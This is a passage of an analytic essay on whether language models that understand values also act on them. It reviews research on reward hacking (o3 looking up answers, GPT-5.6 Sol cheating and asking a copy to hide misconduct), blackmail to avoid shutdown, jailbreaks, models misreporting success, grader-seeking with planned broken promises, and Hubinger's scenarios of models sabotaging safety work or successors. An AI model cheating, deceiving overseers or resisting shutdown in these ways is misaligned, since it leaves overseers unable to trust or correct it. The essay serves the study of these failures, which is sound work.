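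Nick Bostrom made a related claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so the thesis doesn't need Hume to be right about reason. Even if some moral truths would move any fully rational being, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning without being fully rational.

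The thesis rebuts one hopeful argument, that a sufficiently clever machine would be kind because it would see that it ought to be. But it only concerns what is possible, not how often a particular kind of training would produce a clever machine with bad goals. It therefore doesn't refute premise 3 of the optimistic argument, which relies on training to connect understanding to conduct. Bostrom also allowed for exceptions, suggesting that a system may only count as having a motive if the motive is built into the way it makes decisions. By that test, a base model that can describe honesty perfectly well doesn't have honesty as a motive.

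Moral philosophers argue about a human version of the problem. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive to act, and externalists deny this. Their test case is the amoralist, a person who agrees that stealing is wrong and can explain why, but has no motive to avoid it. David Brink argued in *Externalist Moral Realism* (1986) that such a person is conceivable, which would make internalism false.

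Internalists usually answer that the amoralist isn't really making the judgement. R. M. Hare described in *The Language of Morals* (1952) how people can use a moral word as if in inverted commas, so that "good" means only what other people call good. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a device that lets her feel the colours of things through her skin. She could use colour words as accurately as anyone, but philosophers could still dispute whether she had mastered them.

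A language model that calls it clearly wrong to feed expired meat to the neighbour's dog might be in the blind person's position. If so, an internalist would conclude that the model makes no moral judgements, and an externalist would conclude that it makes them but isn't moved by them. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so finding out whether the café assistant will flatter the founder doesn't require settling the dispute.

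Smith's argument for internalism is more useful here, because it suggests an experiment. Suppose a woman plans to vote for one party until a friend convinces her that the other party's policies are right. If she is good and strong-willed, her motive changes along with her judgement. Researchers can change a language model's judgement and see whether its conduct changes too. Nie and colleagues came close to this when they retrained models' ratings of value statements, and the models' conduct changed to match in some cases but not in others.

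### Four standards

People who disagree about whether models care often have different standards in mind. Four of these standards should be kept separate, and the café assistant can illustrate each, with frankness as the value.

1. The model acts on the value by default. When a founder asks for an opinion and nothing pulls the other way, the assistant tells her about the rent.
2. The model acts on the value when doing so costs it its task. If she asks for projections that will get a bank loan, the assistant reports that honest figures won't get one.
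3. The model acts on the value under pressure, or when it expects nobody to check. The assistant mentions a flaw that no rater would have noticed, and doesn't withdraw the point when she gets upset.
4. The model protects the value from change. The assistant objects to being trained on data that reward flattery, or tries to limit what the training does to it.

The toy robot that fetches tea shows why the second standard asks for more than the first. It had a 99% chance of tea by the short route, which was certain to break a vase, and some lower chance p by the long route. If the robot loses w points for a broken vase, it spares the vase when

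w > 0.99 − p

In the original example p was 0.95, so watching the robot take the long route shows only that w is more than 0.04. Suppose w is 0.5 and the long route gets blocked so often that p falls to 0.4. The same robot now breaks the vase, because 0.49 is greater than 0.40. Its concern for the vase hasn't changed, but the second observation measures that concern better. So asking how much a model will give up to stay honest is more informative than asking whether it cares about honesty.

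Watching the robot can also mislead us if it loses points when its owner complains but none for breaking the vase. It will then take the long way around whenever she is home. Only the third standard distinguishes that robot from one that cares about the vase, just as it distinguishes frankness from approval-seeking.

The fourth standard, how firmly a model holds a value, is the most contentious. Someone who cared about honesty would refuse a pill that turned her into a liar, so a model that doesn't object to retraining may seem not to care very much. But developers want to be able to correct their models, and a model might accept correction because it puts more weight on people's control over AI than on its own opinions. A model can also hold a bad value firmly, so meeting this standard is good only if the value is the right one.

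### What would count as evidence

In the debate over Matthew Barnett's essay on GPT-4, several people said the model merely predicted human preferences. One commenter asked how they could know this, and wanted an observation that would be much more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. He thought developers' success in making models flatter less was real evidence that they had some control over the models' motives.

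One person who took up the challenge said that an emulation of a whole human brain would convince him that a machine had values. He was sceptical of language models because they only produce a probability for each possible next token, and the programmer decides what happens after that. This description is fair, but it applies equally to a model that blackmails people and a model that doesn't, so it can't help anyone decide which of the two to trust with access to a company's email.

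The commenter who granted that current models care about people's preferences, but doubted that they care robustly, gave a stronger answer. The four standards are one way to define "robustly", and they also make the mere-prediction view testable. If training had only taught a model to write what a decent assistant would probably write, the model should stop behaving decently when another kind of text becomes more probable, for instance when its situation begins to resemble a thriller. If its good conduct held up in such cases, it would be hard to say how "merely" predicting decent behavior differed from caring.

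### Cheating, and admitting it

The language model closest to an amoralist may be o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave o3 programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. When asked for a fast program, o3 wrote one that looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

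Cheating was rare on METR's broadest set of tasks, at 0.7% of runs, but o3 cheated in every run of one research task. METR suspects this was partly because o3 could see the entire scoring program. The people METR pays to attempt the same tasks also have a reason to cheat, since they earn more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar.

METR also added a sentence or two to the instructions for one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

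| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the gap between 80% and 70% is two runs, which could easily be chance, and none of the additions clearly helped. If the value in question is the user's intention, o3 understood it but fell short of the second standard, even though honesty would only have meant a worse score on a test. METR notes that the Alzheimer's story may have seemed made up to the model, so METR can't rule out that o3 would behave better where the stakes were plainly real.

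METR's explanation is that its tests look more like the exercises where models learn to get high scores than the conversations where they learn to respect users' wishes. By this explanation, o3 learned two sets of habits and applied the wrong one to the tests. o3's understanding was also less consistent than the ten "no" answers suggest. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted, and METR thinks it may see some of those tasks as games where finding a loophole is part of the challenge.

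Newer models still cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

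METR took some comfort from this because it showed that OpenAI could find such behaviour and was willing to report it. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less often, in case that model had learned not to get caught. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they reward honest work and undetected cheating alike. A model that then stops visibly cheating might have come to care about users' intentions, or it might only have learned what the monitor looks for. The third standard distinguishes these two possibilities.

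The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same behaviour in its tests of hacking ability. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, by going outside the task's scope or breaking one of its rules. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which suggests to AISI that the details of each model's training matter a good deal. This gives some mild hope that training can fix the problem.

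AISI then asked the models about what they had done. They didn't always admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, and AISI thinks some of them may have honestly misunderstood the rules. In other cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

These findings complicate the view that a model cheats because it knows better and doesn't care. Some cheating fits that view, and only that kind is direct evidence about caring. In other cases the model looks more like a student who has persuaded himself that the answer sheet was left out on purpose. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit written rationale, often one that presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. It is unclear whether a model that reliably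 finds such excuses lacks knowledge or lacks concern, and the same question remains unsettled for people.

Models also do this in ordinary use. Rogero describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for cases where models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 occasions, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, on which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and used some form of deception. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or wiped its logs. METR assembled the list partly from companies' own publications, so it is evidence that these incidents happen but not of how often.

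The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents recognised this as outside their task, but that ethical concerns "only rarely materially limited" what they did.

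### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 leading models would do something worse than break the rules of a test. It placed them in fictional companies where a model could protect its position or its goal only by doing harm. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Fortune (2025) reported a rate of 79% for DeepSeek-R1, the lowest among the five models Anthropic highlighted.

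The result is relevant to the dispute over knowing and caring because the models acknowledged the ethical constraints in their written reasoning and went ahead anyway. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes the researchers' description of the blackmail as deliberate strategy, "done while fully aware of the unethical nature of the acts". The researchers reported this awareness in every model they tested. In another scenario, which Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", most of the models took an action that led to the executive's death.

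An objector can read these transcripts as the record of an amoralist, who knows an act is wrong and does it anyway, but the model may instead have been continuing a story. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude models had fallen back on what pretraining taught them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Villains in such stories often say that what they are about to do is terrible, and then do it. If the model was completing a story of that kind, its remark about ethics was part of the plot, and is weaker evidence that the model made a moral judgement and overrode it. The model would be no safer to use on this reading, since a real company's email can also take a dramatic turn.

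Circlo, a news site, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 and later Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in these tests, after Anthropic trained them on ethical guidelines together with the reasons behind them. So the failure was not inevitable in language models that understand ethics. The improvement is weaker evidence of caring if the models have learned to recognise the test, which was famous by 2026. But Kutasov and colleagues had success with ethical advice that bore little resemblance to the tests, which is some evidence that the models had learned more than how to recognise them.

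METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June of that year, gives little weight to staged scenarios of any kind and concentrates on what agents did in real work and in difficult assignments. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The best-documented failures in real use are therefore those of a model that wants, or acts as if it wants, to finish its task and look good. They resemble the approval-seeking café assistant much more than Hubinger's deceptive planner.

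### When the instructions are clear

Adrià Garriga-Alonso interprets the same sort of evidence far more hopefully in *Alignment will happen by default; what's next?* He describes current models as "really nice and somewhat naive", and thinks that when they lie or break rules in experiments, someone has usually given them reason to believe they should.

Garriga-Alonso's main example is a test by Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which a ChatGPT-based agent trades shares for a firm. One colleague gives it a tip while warning it about insider trading, and another tells it that everyone is counting on it. The agent buys the shares. Garriga-Alonso compares this to the story of the king who wondered aloud whether no one would rid him of a troublesome priest, because the agent worked out what its managers wanted but couldn't openly ask for, and did it. He was most struck by a later result in the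 same study, in which the researchers could push the rate of misbehaviour to nearly 0% or nearly 100% by putting clear instructions in the system prompt, the text a model is given before a conversation starts.

This is good evidence that the agent cared what its employers wanted, at least by the first standard, but much weaker evidence that it cared whether insider trading was wrong. A trader who thought insider trading was wrong wouldn't do it nearly every time his firm encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso's thesis is openly about "intent-alignment", meaning that models do what developers, and mostly users, intend. The optimistic argument is about human values, though, and a model that faithfully follows intentions will be only as good as the person instructing it. Someone who thinks a powerful AI should defer to people would still find the trading agent's flexibility reassuring.

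The claim about intentions also has problems. In METR's table, o3 planned to cheat in at least 14 of every 20 runs when the instructions told it not to, and in 19 when they asked for the intended method. A reader of Garriga-Alonso's essay pointed to Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of a set of impossible coding tasks even though the prompt asked it to report any that couldn't be done. In the blackmail research, according to The Jerusalem Post, models from other companies frequently disobeyed explicit instructions. Clear instructions were enough in the trading test, but not where a model was trying to pass an automatic check or keep itself running.

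In November 2025, Garriga-Alonso knew about reward hacking but thought there was far less of it than reinforcement learning should have produced if the pessimists were right. He also thought each new release reduced it. GPT-5.6 Sol's record in June 2026 counts against a steady decline, though the studies Rogero surveys disagree on whether stronger models cheat more.

Garriga-Alonso also observed that a model, if asked, will say that it is cheating and that this is bad. METR had reported the same behaviour in o3 as a cause for concern, but he saw it as useful because developers can use a model's honest judgement to police its own conduct. This argument about safety has some force, and he cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), in which training against a lie detector reduced a model's lies from 25% to 5%. But it depends on models continuing to admit what they have done, and AISI's 2026 tests found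 that they often didn't.

It can be hard to agree on even one case, as commenters showed in a long argument under his essay. A user had given ChatGPT a scanned article and asked for quotations, and it supplied several that weren't in the document. The user called this something close to lying, since the quotations were just what he had hoped to find and the model had given no hint that it couldn't read the file. Another commenter thought this was how hallucination works, since a model that invents a weather report will produce something that looks like one without any wish to deceive.

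Garriga-Alonso repeated the request with a model whose reasoning he could inspect. He found that it had tried to read the scan, failed, and then searched the web for a copy of the article. Its short quotations were accurate, but it never told him that the file was unreadable. The false quotations alone couldn't have shown whether the first model knew it was misleading anyone. The second model's reasoning was more informative because it showed that the model had the relevant fact and left it out.

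### What jailbreaks show

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* presents jailbreaks as a test that the optimistic argument should easily pass. The rule against helping someone commit an obvious atrocity is simple and appears throughout the training text. No rater approved of an answer that broke it, so the training signal wasn't misleading, as it is when founders approve of answers that flatter them. Companies have strong commercial reasons to enforce the rule, and capable researchers have worked on it for years. If a little training can connect behaviour to a value the model already understands, it should have done so here, yet people still jailbreak new models within days of their release.

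The case is stronger than most because the training data were correct, yet the model appears to have learned something narrower than the rule. When an assistant flatters a founder, by contrast, an optimist can blame the raters for rewarding flattery.

One reply is that a jailbroken model was deceived. Many jailbreaks describe false circumstances in which helping would be the decent thing to do. A model that falls for one is gullible, and the trick would be pointless if the model had no moral sense to appeal to. A commenter compared such a model to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy who destroys a planet because adults have told him he is playing a simulation. On this view, the remedy is better judgement, which may come with greater capability. The evidence Garriga-Alonso cites for this is mixed. Researchers at FAR AI found that, without specific safety training, larger models weren't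 consistently harder to jailbreak, although they learned more from each example of that training.

This defence works for the jailbreaks it describes, but other jailbreaks don't give the model any false belief that would justify helping. They change the form of the request but leave its meaning plain, and the essay cites evidence that models still recognise such requests as harmful while they comply. Another commenter compared this to a man who is talked into a murder without threats or rewards and knows it is wrong, so he can't be excused as gullible. The commenters disagreed about which kind of jailbreak is more common, and none of them had counted.

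Another reply is that the assistant isn't the one answering. A language model can write as many characters, and some jailbreaks work by getting it to write as someone other than the helpful assistant that fine-tuning established, whose values may be intact. The commenter who made this argument compared asking whether a whole language model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed. Other optimists have made the related argument that the model is still being controlled successfully, but by the user instead of the developer. One of them compared it to a ping-pong ball, which reverses direction because it is hit, not because of an inner tendency.

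The essay's author answered that what matters is whether the system as a whole is safe, and split the optimistic claim into two parts. It has to be easy to train a character with good values, and easy to ensure that only this character ever answers, even when someone tries to summon another. Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second part and weaker evidence against the first. This division seems right. It also clarifies where the ping-pong comparison belongs, since the third standard is meant to rule out a value that passes to whoever spoke last.

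Giving in to pressure doesn't by itself show that a model doesn't care, since people also give in to enough pressure or a skilful enough liar, and we don't conclude that they care about nothing. Jailbreaks are damaging evidence mainly because they take so little pressure. Rewording a request in a way that wouldn't sway a conscientious pharmacist has been enough to get past a model's training. Models do refuse the great majority of plainly harmful requests, so avoiding harm has some weight in their decisions, but their refusals depend more on the familiar form of the request than on the harm.

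### Protecting a value from training

There is little evidence yet on the fourth standard, and it doesn't point clearly towards safety. Garriga-Alonso regards Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model that resisted attempts to make it harmful, as very strongly aligned, and guesses that it would have accepted correction towards better values. He also expected models to accept correction if developers asked them to during training, and he invited Anthropic to check. But in 2025 METR raised the possibility that a model with bad goals might cheat in training to keep those goals from being trained away. Such a model would meet the fourth standard, and its high scores would make the training look successful.

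## Whether values hold up under more training and greater capability

Suppose light fine-tuning has worked, and the café assistant is frank with founders because training connected its answers to a concept of honest advice. Premise 4 requires that connection to last. Developers will go on to train the same model on coding and research tasks that reward results rather than frankness. They will also use it to help build a more capable successor, and people will give both models work that nobody can check.

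### Whether good judgement spreads further than skill

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that an AI's good conduct carries over to new situations better than its abilities do, the reverse of what pessimists have long expected. He had noticed a passing remark in a paper on preference training that a reward model usually generalises better than the assistant it trains, and he thought this applied far more broadly.

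One of Millidge's reasons is that reward models are small and easy to train. Developers often make one by adding a single layer to a language model, with far less effort than they put into the model's abilities. Judging an outcome is also usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. People also learn values early. Young children know what they want, and know when things haven't gone their way, long before they can do much about it. Millidge thinks a language model similarly picks up values with almost no extra effort, because people discuss them so much in the text it learns to predict. Finally, a judge loses little by treating every doubtful outcome as bad, whereas an agent that avoided everything doubtful would get nothing done.

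Soares thinks capabilities generalise further than alignment, and considers this one of the central technical problems. He expects some future AI to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats, much as people reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives described in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions as well as it answers others. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities generalise far beyond its training, and it still thinks clearly but is no longer willing to be shut down.

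Soares explains this with what he calls an attractor well. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so capable systems get pulled towards similar ways of thinking. The goal a system applies its thinking to is a "free parameter", and nothing pulls it towards human wishes as strongly. Worse, clear thinking works against the restraints on a system, since a system that reasons well about almost any goal will notice that being shut down would stop it from reaching that goal.

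Much of this disagreement comes from the word "generalise", which can mean that a model judges new cases correctly or that its good judgement still guides what it does in them. Suppose a founder asks the café assistant about a clinic that will sell a worthless remedy, a case no rater saw. The assistant might rate a flattering answer as bad, if asked, and write that answer anyway. Millidge's points about small reward models, proofs and caution all concern judging. His point about children does too, because a child judges outcomes by her own desires, and nobody doubts that an AI would know what it wanted.

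Soares accepts that models will judge moral dilemmas well, but he wrote that it would be a mistake to take comfort from language models doing as well on these as on other questions. He added that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make a cleverer chimp more likely to give up its hunger drive and eat only for the sake of its genes.

So Millidge could be right about judgement and Soares about motives. Millidge's claim would still be useful, because if the judge stayed reliable in new situations, developers could use it to keep correcting the model there. But this supports continued supervision, whereas the optimistic argument is about a small amount of training. The judge would also have to withstand the model it supervises. Millidge conceded that a reward model may have weaknesses that an assistant could find if developers trained the assistant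 directly against it, especially when the assistant is much more powerful, as it typically is.

According to more recent arguments on Soares's side, a model can correct false beliefs from training more reliably than flawed desires. Suppose bad data teach a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. When it later works on a suspension bridge, a wrong logarithm will make its code fail or its simulation go wrong, so it will look for the mistake and stop trusting the rule. Now suppose bad data leave a model wanting to be nice but also wanting people to depend on it. It may notice this, but no calculation will fail as a result. If it decides to change, it can only judge by its present desires, and it might give up the niceness rather than the wish for people to depend on it.

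This contrast is too sharp for a model that wants to do whatever people want, as Martin Luther, in the analogy, wants to do whatever the Bible says. Such a model can check its behaviour against people's wishes, and could treat a complaint from a dependent user as evidence of a mistake. Pessimists accept this but point out that training must first instil the desire, and make it strong enough to override the model's other desires. Whether values last may therefore depend on whether training instils this desire or only a collection of well-meaning habits, which would give the model no reason to correct its errors.

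### What a little more training undoes

Experimenters can test part of premise 4 by training a well-behaved model a little further and checking how much of its good behaviour remains. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity.

Their explanation treats a language model as a device for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so training on several data sets amounts to compressing them all with one limited code. When new data arrive, the code has to change, and it saves the most bits overall by staying good at the largest data set. Ji and colleagues derive a rule for two data sets, D₁ and D₂:

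size of D₁ × loss of fit to D₁ ≈ size of D₂ × loss of fit to D₂

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where pulling on them stretches the weaker spring more. Olmo 3's pretraining had about 130 times as many tokens as its fine-tuning. By this rule, further training on something else would damage the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about 130 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The figure is a rough guide, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and assumes a particular distribution of text. The theorem also describes a model fitted to all the data at once, whereas developers train in stages and the latest stage may count for more.

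In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models on three data sets and saved three snapshots along the way. They then trained earlier snapshots to imitate the answers of later ones, and later snapshots to imitate earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, training error was lower when later snapshots imitated earlier ones, though sometimes only barely, as with 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is suggestive at best, because training error also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier snapshots may have written answers that were easier to imitate.

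In a second, more worrying experiment, Ji and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. Safety fell steeply at first, then more slowly. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of another small model that had more pretraining.

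The second experiment exaggerates what normal training would do, because a data set of unsafe answers is much more harmful than raters who occasionally reward flattery. However, Ji and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened a model's safeguards. Their models were small, and they couldn't afford to test the effect across a model's whole life cycle.

Even so, elasticity counts somewhat against the idea that a little training pushes a model into a "good attractor". These models returned to whatever behaviour they had learned in pretraining, whether good or bad. If the effect grows with model size and pretraining data, more of either would give a model a better concept of human values but also make light training easier to undo. This is consistent with the early GPT-3 experiment, in which 80 answers improved the largest model the most. Perhaps larger models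 are easier to push in either direction.

Good behaviour doesn't always fade this way. In the midtraining experiments, it seemed to last better when the later training rewarded similar conduct.

### Siding with the grader

Much of the later training is reinforcement learning on tasks that software can score. The scoring software, called a grader, might run a program's tests or compare an answer with the correct one. A model that does what its users want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

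In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. Their method has four steps.

1. Write thousands of documents about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and some other party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader likes double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership likes single ones. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy.
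2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks, and record the share of programs, R, in which each uses double quotation marks.
4. Compare the two rates.

The comparison uses log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), so that rates near 0% or 100% don't hide an effect:

gap = log-odds of R when the grader likes double quotes − log-odds of R when the other party does

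A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise this as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents include a second party because, when earlier versions described only one party's preferences, models assumed that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

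Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of an open OpenAI model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the party each copy was trained to please. But the copy trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned toward the grader.

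They then applied the method to four snapshots from a single reinforcement learning run of o3, the reasoning model that cheated often in METR's tests. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three coding-style questions, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader rose from the earliest snapshot to the latest, whether the other party was users, the leadership or European law. The gaps between those other parties changed less, so the later snapshots weren't just absorbing the documents better. The rise was clear on short programming problems but patchy on some longer tasks.

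Because quotation marks don't matter much, the team repeated the test using honesty instead. In one world the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and the leadership demanded honesty, and in the other the two swapped goals. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
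|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the grader would run only the program's tests. It made the promise while planning to break it.

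When both snapshots believed that the grader rewarded honesty (right-hand column), the late one was more honest. Someone who tested them only under that belief would have concluded that reinforcement learning had improved the model's character.

These results come from one run and mostly from coding, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released had safety training that these snapshots lacked. But a separate comparison supports the general idea. An open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests was far more sensitive to beliefs about the grader than the original model. Its coding style shifted towards the grader's taste by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

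Højmark and colleagues think reinforcement learning has this effect because working out what the grader rewards is a good strategy in almost every task. Suppose developers run a million training attempts spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that helps with only one kind gets practiced in about 1,000 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can help in nearly all of the million. Adding more kinds of task without adding attempts reduces the practice each trick gets, but not the practice this strategy gets.

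Following the grader and trying to do what the user wants earn different rewards only where the grader makes a mistake, and there the reward always favours following the grader. This holds even if, as an optimist can answer, trying to do what the user wants is useful everywhere too. The café calculation applies again, with evidence from flawed tests instead of tired raters. Variety won't help unless some of the tasks have graders that catch what the others miss.

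These experiments don't refute the optimistic argument that a small amount of fine-tuning might connect a model to a concept it already has. But developers keep training after that, and the next stage may be larger and reward something else. Because so little fine-tuning made the connection, later training could weaken it. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, too, reinforcement learning changed the model's behavior on unfamiliar tests more than training on documents about good AI did.

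### The hard cases, and learning from failure

Evan Hubinger thinks today's models are well aligned but is still worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 essay adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, he imagines choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection and what a median human would. He calls the choice close and says he would probably pick Claude.

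He worries that developers have faced only easy versions of the problem. People can still understand what current models do, so they can recognise and correct bad behaviour. They will lose that ability when models do things too complex to follow. Models have already behaved well for the wrong reasons, but the ones caught were easy to spot and often wrote down their bad intentions.

At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chances that three processes would lead to catastrophe. He gave 5 to 10% to pretraining alone producing a model with bad goals, and by late 2025 he had cut this to 1 to 5%, which favours premise 1. In 2024 he also gave 10 to 15% to reinforcement learning accidentally bringing out a bad character that the model learned in pretraining. So far these characters have resembled fictional villains and have been easy to spot. Hubinger expects that to change, because a character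 no cleverer than a film villain will do badly in training meant for a very capable model. He expects training to then favour the model's best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, which might include hiding its intentions.

Hubinger gave the highest figure, 20 to 25%, to training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gathering resources, gaining influence and staying in operation. He thinks small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a character the base model already had, and that developers were still largely at this stage when he wrote. He expects enough training on long tasks to produce a coherent agent with long-term goals instead. Such an agent would usually have a reason to behave well until deployment, and once it behaved well, training would no longer correct its goals. If he is right, the optimistic argument could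 be correct about every model trained so far and still fail for later ones.

One reply is that developers don't have to succeed the first time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment, as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because new models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far followed a smooth trend. For the same reason, he trusts each model to help supervise the next. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, also told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step, but said they were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet.

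Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope and that it may well work. He worries more about a model with bad goals helping to design its successors than about a new model seizing power at once. Such a model could make the next one loyal to itself and leave seizing power to its successors. It could also ruin a safety experiment by changing a plus sign to a minus, which takes so little reasoning that a monitor reading its thoughts might see nothing. He adds that the gap between model generations may be growing, since progress has been exponential. Another researcher objected that progress looks linear on many benchmark scales, and that it isn't clear which scale measures how hard a model is to supervise.

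Trial and error works when people can see the errors. Blackmail was easy to see, and Anthropic found training that reduced it. The late o3 snapshot is a harder case, because it would have passed a test of honesty if it had thought the grader wanted honesty.

The evidence on whether people can keep seeing the errors is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, though he thinks a lot will break down once models are far beyond human ability. In *Alignment is not solved*, a member of one developer's alignment team describes spending much of 2025 on supervising hard tasks with no clear right answer, making little progress and finding no firm explanation why. The writer warns that once people can't follow what models are doing, improving them would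 feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

### How exact the aim must be

If training always shifts a model's values slightly off target, premise 4 depends on how much error is tolerable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is almost no room for error once an AI is powerful enough.

Suppose a scoring rule matches human judgement except on one option in a million, which is worthless but scores higher than anything good. Someone who uses the rule to choose among 100 options will pick one of these worthless options about once in 10,000 tries. A machine that searches ten million options, far fewer than a superintelligence would search, will almost certainly find one and choose it because it has the highest score.

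Carlsmith accepts this for machines that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can. He adds that the reasoning seems to prove too much, since people's values also differ slightly from one another, and it would imply that most people's ideal futures are nearly worthless to everyone else. But he mainly objects to the goal of building what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, whose values are so good that people could let it run the future without ever correcting it. He notes that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over, though it would do good things afterwards. Carlsmith wants developers to build something closer to what Yudkowsky calls a "corrigible" AI, which has imperfect values but accepts correction and doesn't take over. Carlsmith's version would follow instructions and reject any option that involves escaping human control.

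He thinks rejecting bad options takes less precision than finding the best possible future, because it resembles recognising a cat in a photograph. Image classifiers work in ways that are strange to people, and specially made images can fool them, but they usually recognise cats in photographs unlike any they have seen. Producing the most catlike image possible would be a much harder test of their concept of a cat.

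Carlsmith also imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Schmonesty might still stop the AI from lying its way to power, since that may not be one of the odd cases. Two honest people will also disagree about some far-fetched examples, and we don't usually conclude that one of them can't be trusted. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to catastrophe, but no comparable argument about a slightly wrong disposition to accept correction.

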